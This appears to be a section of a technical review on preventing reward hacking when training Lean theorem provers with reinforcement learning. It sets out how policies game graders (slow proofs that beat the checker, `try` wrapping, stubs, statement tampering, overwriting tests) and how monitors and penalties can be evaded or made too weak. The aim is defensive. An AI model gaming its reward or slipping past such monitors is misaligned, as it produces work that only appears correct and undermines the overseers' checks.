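Combining the two judges also creates an incentive to write slow proofs. Lean's result counts only if it arrives before the predictor finishes, so a wrong proof is more likely to be accepted if Lean takes a long time to reject it. With the full predictor, the share of proofs that Lean checked in time stayed between 42.8% and 43.7%, which gives no sign that the policy learned to slow Lean down. With ModernBERT, the share fell from 36.7% to 28.5% and then recovered to 33.4%. Either slower proofs or changes in the predictor's running time could have caused the fall.

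## Which safeguards from code training would work for provers?

Safeguards for a prover must keep false proofs from earning the reward for success and keep failed proofs from earning better grades without coming closer to a proof. Lean's checking tools do the first well. The most dependable way to do the second is to give every failure the same score, which means giving up error grades.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost | Fit for provers |
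|---|---|---|---|
| minimum length | blank output | forces padding | poor |
| rejecting `sorry` | stubs | no credit for outlines | good |
| KL penalty or supervised loss | fast drift towards rare tricks | slower discovery | partial |
| similarity to a reference | stubs | penalises other solutions | poor |
| fixed statement and independent recheck | tampering | time, some lost valid proofs | good |
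| one score for all failures | gaming of error grades | no signal when every attempt fails | good |
| potential-based shaping | gains from stubs and padding | can't grade a finished output | only for single tactics |
| penalty for detected gaming | whatever the monitor detects | false alarms | good only with exact detection |

### Rules on the output

In CompCoder's completion task, Wang and colleagues required each new ending to have at least as many tokens as the one they had cut off. This ruled out very short endings and was a mild restriction, since the original ending met it. A policy could still reach the required length by adding a comment.

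In Lean, the shortest proof is often a good one. This is a complete proof of the earlier example:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q :=
  ⟨hp, hq⟩
```

A minimum proof length would force the policy to pad short proofs. There is also some evidence that favouring short proofs helps. Kim and Yun compared time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for Lean's check during training. Five seconds was too short even for fairly simple proofs, but 15 seconds gave the best overall results, and 10 seconds sometimes beat 30. They suspect that discarding slow, complicated proofs pushed the prover towards concise ones that generalise better.

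A rule against `sorry` fits much better, because a finished proof never needs it. The rule should use Lean's list of axioms instead of the warning on the theorem, because the list also covers the helper theorems that the proof depends on. The Lean Language Reference notes that a theorem can look fully proved in the editor while one of these helper theorems still contains `sorry`. The drawback of the rule is that a careful outline with one gap scores no better than a blank answer.

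### Staying near the starting model

A KL penalty has a predictable effect if training runs long enough. Compared with the starting model, the policy's odds of writing output A instead of output B change by a factor of

e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward is the Lean version of CodeRL's scale. Wrapping a failed tactic in `try` raises the reward by 0.3, so training multiplies the ratio of wrapped to unwrapped failures by about 20. A correct proof earns 1.6 more than a failed tactic, so training multiplies the ratio of correct proofs to unwrapped failures by about nine million. But if the starting model gives each token of a 100-token proof a probability of 0.8, it writes that proof only about once in five billion attempts. If nearly all its other outputs contain a failed tactic, the proof would still make up only about 0.2% of outputs after training. Halving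 β would make the proof common, but it would also raise the factor for `try` from 20 to about 400.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model also preserves that model's existing habits. Programs like `print(0)` are rare answers to programming problems, but human-written Lean files routinely use `try`, and unfinished ones contain `sorry`. A prover can therefore stay close to such text and still exploit the grading.

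A supervised loss on known proofs has a similar effect but needs a collection of proofs without tricks. Shojaee and colleagues replaced the supervised loss with a KL penalty because they expected the loss to cause memorisation. The scores that Liu and colleagues list for models trained on APPS and tested on MBPP give little support for this. PPOCoder, which used the KL penalty, has a pass@1 of 26.1%, against 25.7% for CodeRL and 30.4% for RLTF, which both used the supervised loss. The systems also differ in other ways, so these scores don't show which restraint is better.

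Liu and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature; higher temperatures make improbable tokens more common. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 during training increased RLTF's pass@1 from 1.34% to 1.45%. The difference is small, but it fits the concern that keeping a policy too close to its usual output slows discovery.

### Similarity to a reference proof

PPOCoder's matching scores discourage stubs but also penalise correct programs that use another method, and this problem is worse for proofs. The two-symbol proof above shares hardly any syntax with the version that splits the goal and closes each half, yet both are valid. Automated tactics make valid proofs differ even more, since one call can replace many lines of manual steps.

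A designer could limit the damage by scoring similarity to a reference proof only when a proof fails, and keeping that score below the reward for success. The policy could still earn reward by imitating how the reference looks. A reference is more useful for checking the theorem statement, where any difference in meaning is a reason to reject the proof.

### Fixing the statement and checking again

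RLTF ran its unit tests in separate processes for reliability, not to stop the policy from interfering with them. A prover needs stronger isolation because Lean can execute code while it compiles a proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones.

For such proofs it recommends Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers built for AI mathematics competitions. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, describes a procedure with these main steps:

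1. The designer writes a trusted file that contains the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The policy's file repeats the statement and adds a proof.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits the files that their code can change.
3. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use.
4. It rejects the proof if it depends on an axiom that the designer hasn't allowed.
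5. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel again, outside the sandbox. The designer can also require approval from nanoda, a second kernel.

Checking proofs with Comparator blocks changed statements, redefined functions, false axioms and most ways of bypassing the kernel. The remaining risk is a fault in the sandbox, the kernel or Comparator itself.

Comparator can't repair a bad problem. If the statement leaves a definition for the policy to fill in, the policy may still be able to repeat the question as its answer, so the Comparator page requires another verifier, possibly a person, for every such problem.

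SafeVerify is a simpler alternative. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it replays two compiled files through the kernel, compares their statements and definitions, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It has versions for rechecking the miniF2F solutions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. But it doesn't compile the files, so the designer has to supply a sandbox for compilation. Rute adds that SafeVerify trusts any file the proof imports.

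Both tools sometimes reject valid proofs. Rute warns that such tools can reject one over extremely minor differences in syntax. They also can't recheck proofs that use `native_decide`, which give the kernel nothing to replay. A prover trained with these tools would have to learn other methods for long calculations.

Axiom Math's *comparator* describes the company's Comparator service as slower and more thorough than its ordinary proof check. In training, though, only proofs that pass the ordinary check need the second one. If 20% of attempts pass, the other 80% add no extra checking time. The ordinary check must also run in a sandbox, or a proof could alter the trusted file before Comparator reads it.

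The simplest precaution is to limit which files the policy can change. In *lean eval*, a benchmark that uses Comparator, solvers write their proofs in their own submission files. Reservoir's *lean eval* lists the statement and the configuration among the trusted files that solvers shouldn't edit. A training system could enforce the same division by copying only the policy's proof into a fresh folder.

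### One score for every failure

Independent checks don't affect how a reward grades failed proofs. Under a binary reward, wrapping a step in `try`, deleting steps, or adding easy goals earns nothing unless it helps complete the proof.

If all failures get the same penalty, the prover gets no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. This may matter little on problems the prover can sometimes solve, since Kim and Yun's prover gained about as much on miniF2F with equal penalties as with graded ones.

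A compromise is to give partial credit only to steps that an accepted proof needs. Otherwise, a policy could earn credit by padding a correct proof with lines such as `have h1 : True := trivial`. The designer could delete one step at a time and check the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the deleted step earns nothing. The tactic version of the earlier proof fails without `apply And.intro`, so that step would earn credit.

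For a proof with 20 tactics, this takes 20 more checks. It can also miss useful work, because if two steps each do the same job, the proof still passes when either one is removed, and neither gets credit. The designer could extend the credit to failed proofs that begin with the same steps as an accepted one. The policy would then learn which parts of a failed proof were sound, but only on theorems it proves at least once.

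### Potential-based shaping

There is one form of partial credit that never changes which policy is better. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described it for reinforcement learning in general. It uses a potential, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state according to how promising the state looks. For a prover, the state is the theorem together with the proof written so far. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ earns an extra reward:

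F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Adding up the extra rewards over T steps, each with its discount, gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of the potential differences, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the final state's potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The starting state s₀ is the bare theorem, so the total is the same for every proof of that theorem the policy might write.

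For example, let γ be 1 and let the potential be minus the number of open goals, or zero once the policy stops writing. The theorem `both` starts with one goal. Splitting it leaves two, and each `exact` closes one.

| Step | Complete proof | Stops with one goal open | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | −1 | −1 | – |
| `exact hp` | +1 | +1 | – |
| `exact hq` | +1 | – | – |
| stop writing | 0 | +1 | +1 |
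| total | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The reward for an accepted proof is added on top, so the complete proof still scores highest. The blank answer scores no higher than an honest attempt that fails. Easy goals don't raise the score either, because opening a goal subtracts one point and closing it only restores that point. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly observes that single steps in a loop may earn a positive extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

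When episodes have a finite length, the guarantee requires the potential to end at zero, as shown in work by Grześ that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites. If the potential instead stayed at minus the number of open goals, the blank answer would total 0 and a proof that split the goal and then stopped would total −1, so the blank answer would again score higher than an honest attempt.

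For this reason, a grade on the finished output can't be potential-based shaping. CodeRL's scale equals a binary reward of −1 or +1 plus a bonus of 0.4 for a crash and 0.7 for a wrong answer. Two failed programs for the same problem can receive different bonuses, but potential-based shaping adds the same total to both. A one-time bonus, such as one for compiling, isn't safe either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus can't be collected repeatedly but can still change which course of action earns more reward.

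Ng and colleagues also proved that extra step rewards other than potential-based shaping can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. But on CodeRL's scale, a policy that solves every problem still earns the most, and only the ranking of weaker policies can change. Potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking.

Shaping can change the timing of credit. It has no effect when GRPO uses a single advantage for a whole output, because it adds the same constant to every reward in the group, and subtracting the group average removes that constant. It matters to algorithms that credit each step separately. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for some of these algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as starting with the potential as a first guess of each state's value. Shaping can therefore speed up or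 slow down learning, depending on how good that guess is.

Kim and Yun use this theory to interpret their tactic scores. Their ideal potential is the probability that the policy will complete the proof from its current state. If this probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after a sound step and drops to zero at the first error, the two steps earn +0.3 and −0.5. Their actual scores, −0.05 for a sound tactic and −0.1 for a faulty one, only imitate this pattern. Three sound tactics followed by a faulty one total −0.25, while a single faulty tactic gets −0.1, so the total isn't constant. Kim and Yun therefore claim no guarantee.

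They also tried crediting each tactic with the sum of later rewards, which is closer to the theorem's setting. With 32 attempts, this version solved 55.3% of miniF2F, compared with 57.1% with the immediate scores. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, adds a true potential difference to GRPO. It presents the theorem only as an argument for the form of its reward, because GRPO's normalisation breaks the theorem's exact conditions.

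### Penalising detected gaming

The last safeguard is to leave the loophole open and try to catch the outputs that use it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026) compares several ways of doing this on Qwen3-4B. In the coding experiments, the model could overwrite the function that tested its program. Without a safeguard, the trained model gamed the test in about 79% of its answers, compared with roughly 0% when the researchers closed the loophole.

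They used a monitor to flag suspicious outputs. A penalty then lowered the reward of a flagged output, while screening removed it from the update. They trained each combination three times:

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact check | 100% | about 0% gamed | 0.9% gamed |
| probe of the model's internal activity | about 80% with penalty | 0% gamed | one run learned to game |
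| language-model judge | about 50% | gaming mostly prevented | two runs learned to game |

With the exact check, the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The judge also offered protection, but it flagged many legitimate programs, and the model learned much less. When monitors were equally accurate, screening hurt coding performance slightly less than penalties did, but it failed more often. Screening removes flagged outputs from training without making the behaviour in them less likely.

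The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable and drops this instruction afterwards. They hoped the model would link the behaviour to the instruction. Results ranged from little gaming to almost complete gaming, and the prompt that prevented the most gaming also reduced coding performance the most.

Even an accurate monitor can fail if the penalty is too small. The researchers degraded the exact check to 90% accuracy, and one of the three penalised runs learned to game. A correct program earned 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5, including 0.5 for correct formatting. A caught output lost 3 points and also ended up with 0.5. With one gamed output in ten slipping through, gaming earned

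0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, more than an honest failure. Any deduction above 3.33 would have reversed this. The researchers suggest 4, but a larger deduction also does more harm whenever it hits an honest program.

Optimisation can also make the monitor less accurate. In runs where the model learned to game the reward, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points. In one run with the judge, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to establish that the model had learned to evade it.

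The result with the exact check is the most encouraging for provers, because Lean can detect `sorry`, forbidden axioms and changed statements without a learned judge. It is then enough to score proofs with any of these as ordinary failures. An extra penalty would make the grades for failures unequal again. If one of eight failed proofs contains `sorry` and scores below the rest, GRPO gives each of the other seven an advantage of about +0.38, although none of them is correct.

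No exact test can identify evasive uses of `try` or legal but useless steps, because the same line can be legitimate in another proof. Detecting them would take a judge or a probe. The coding results suggest that a judge that often flags legitimate proofs could harm learning more than the error grades help it.
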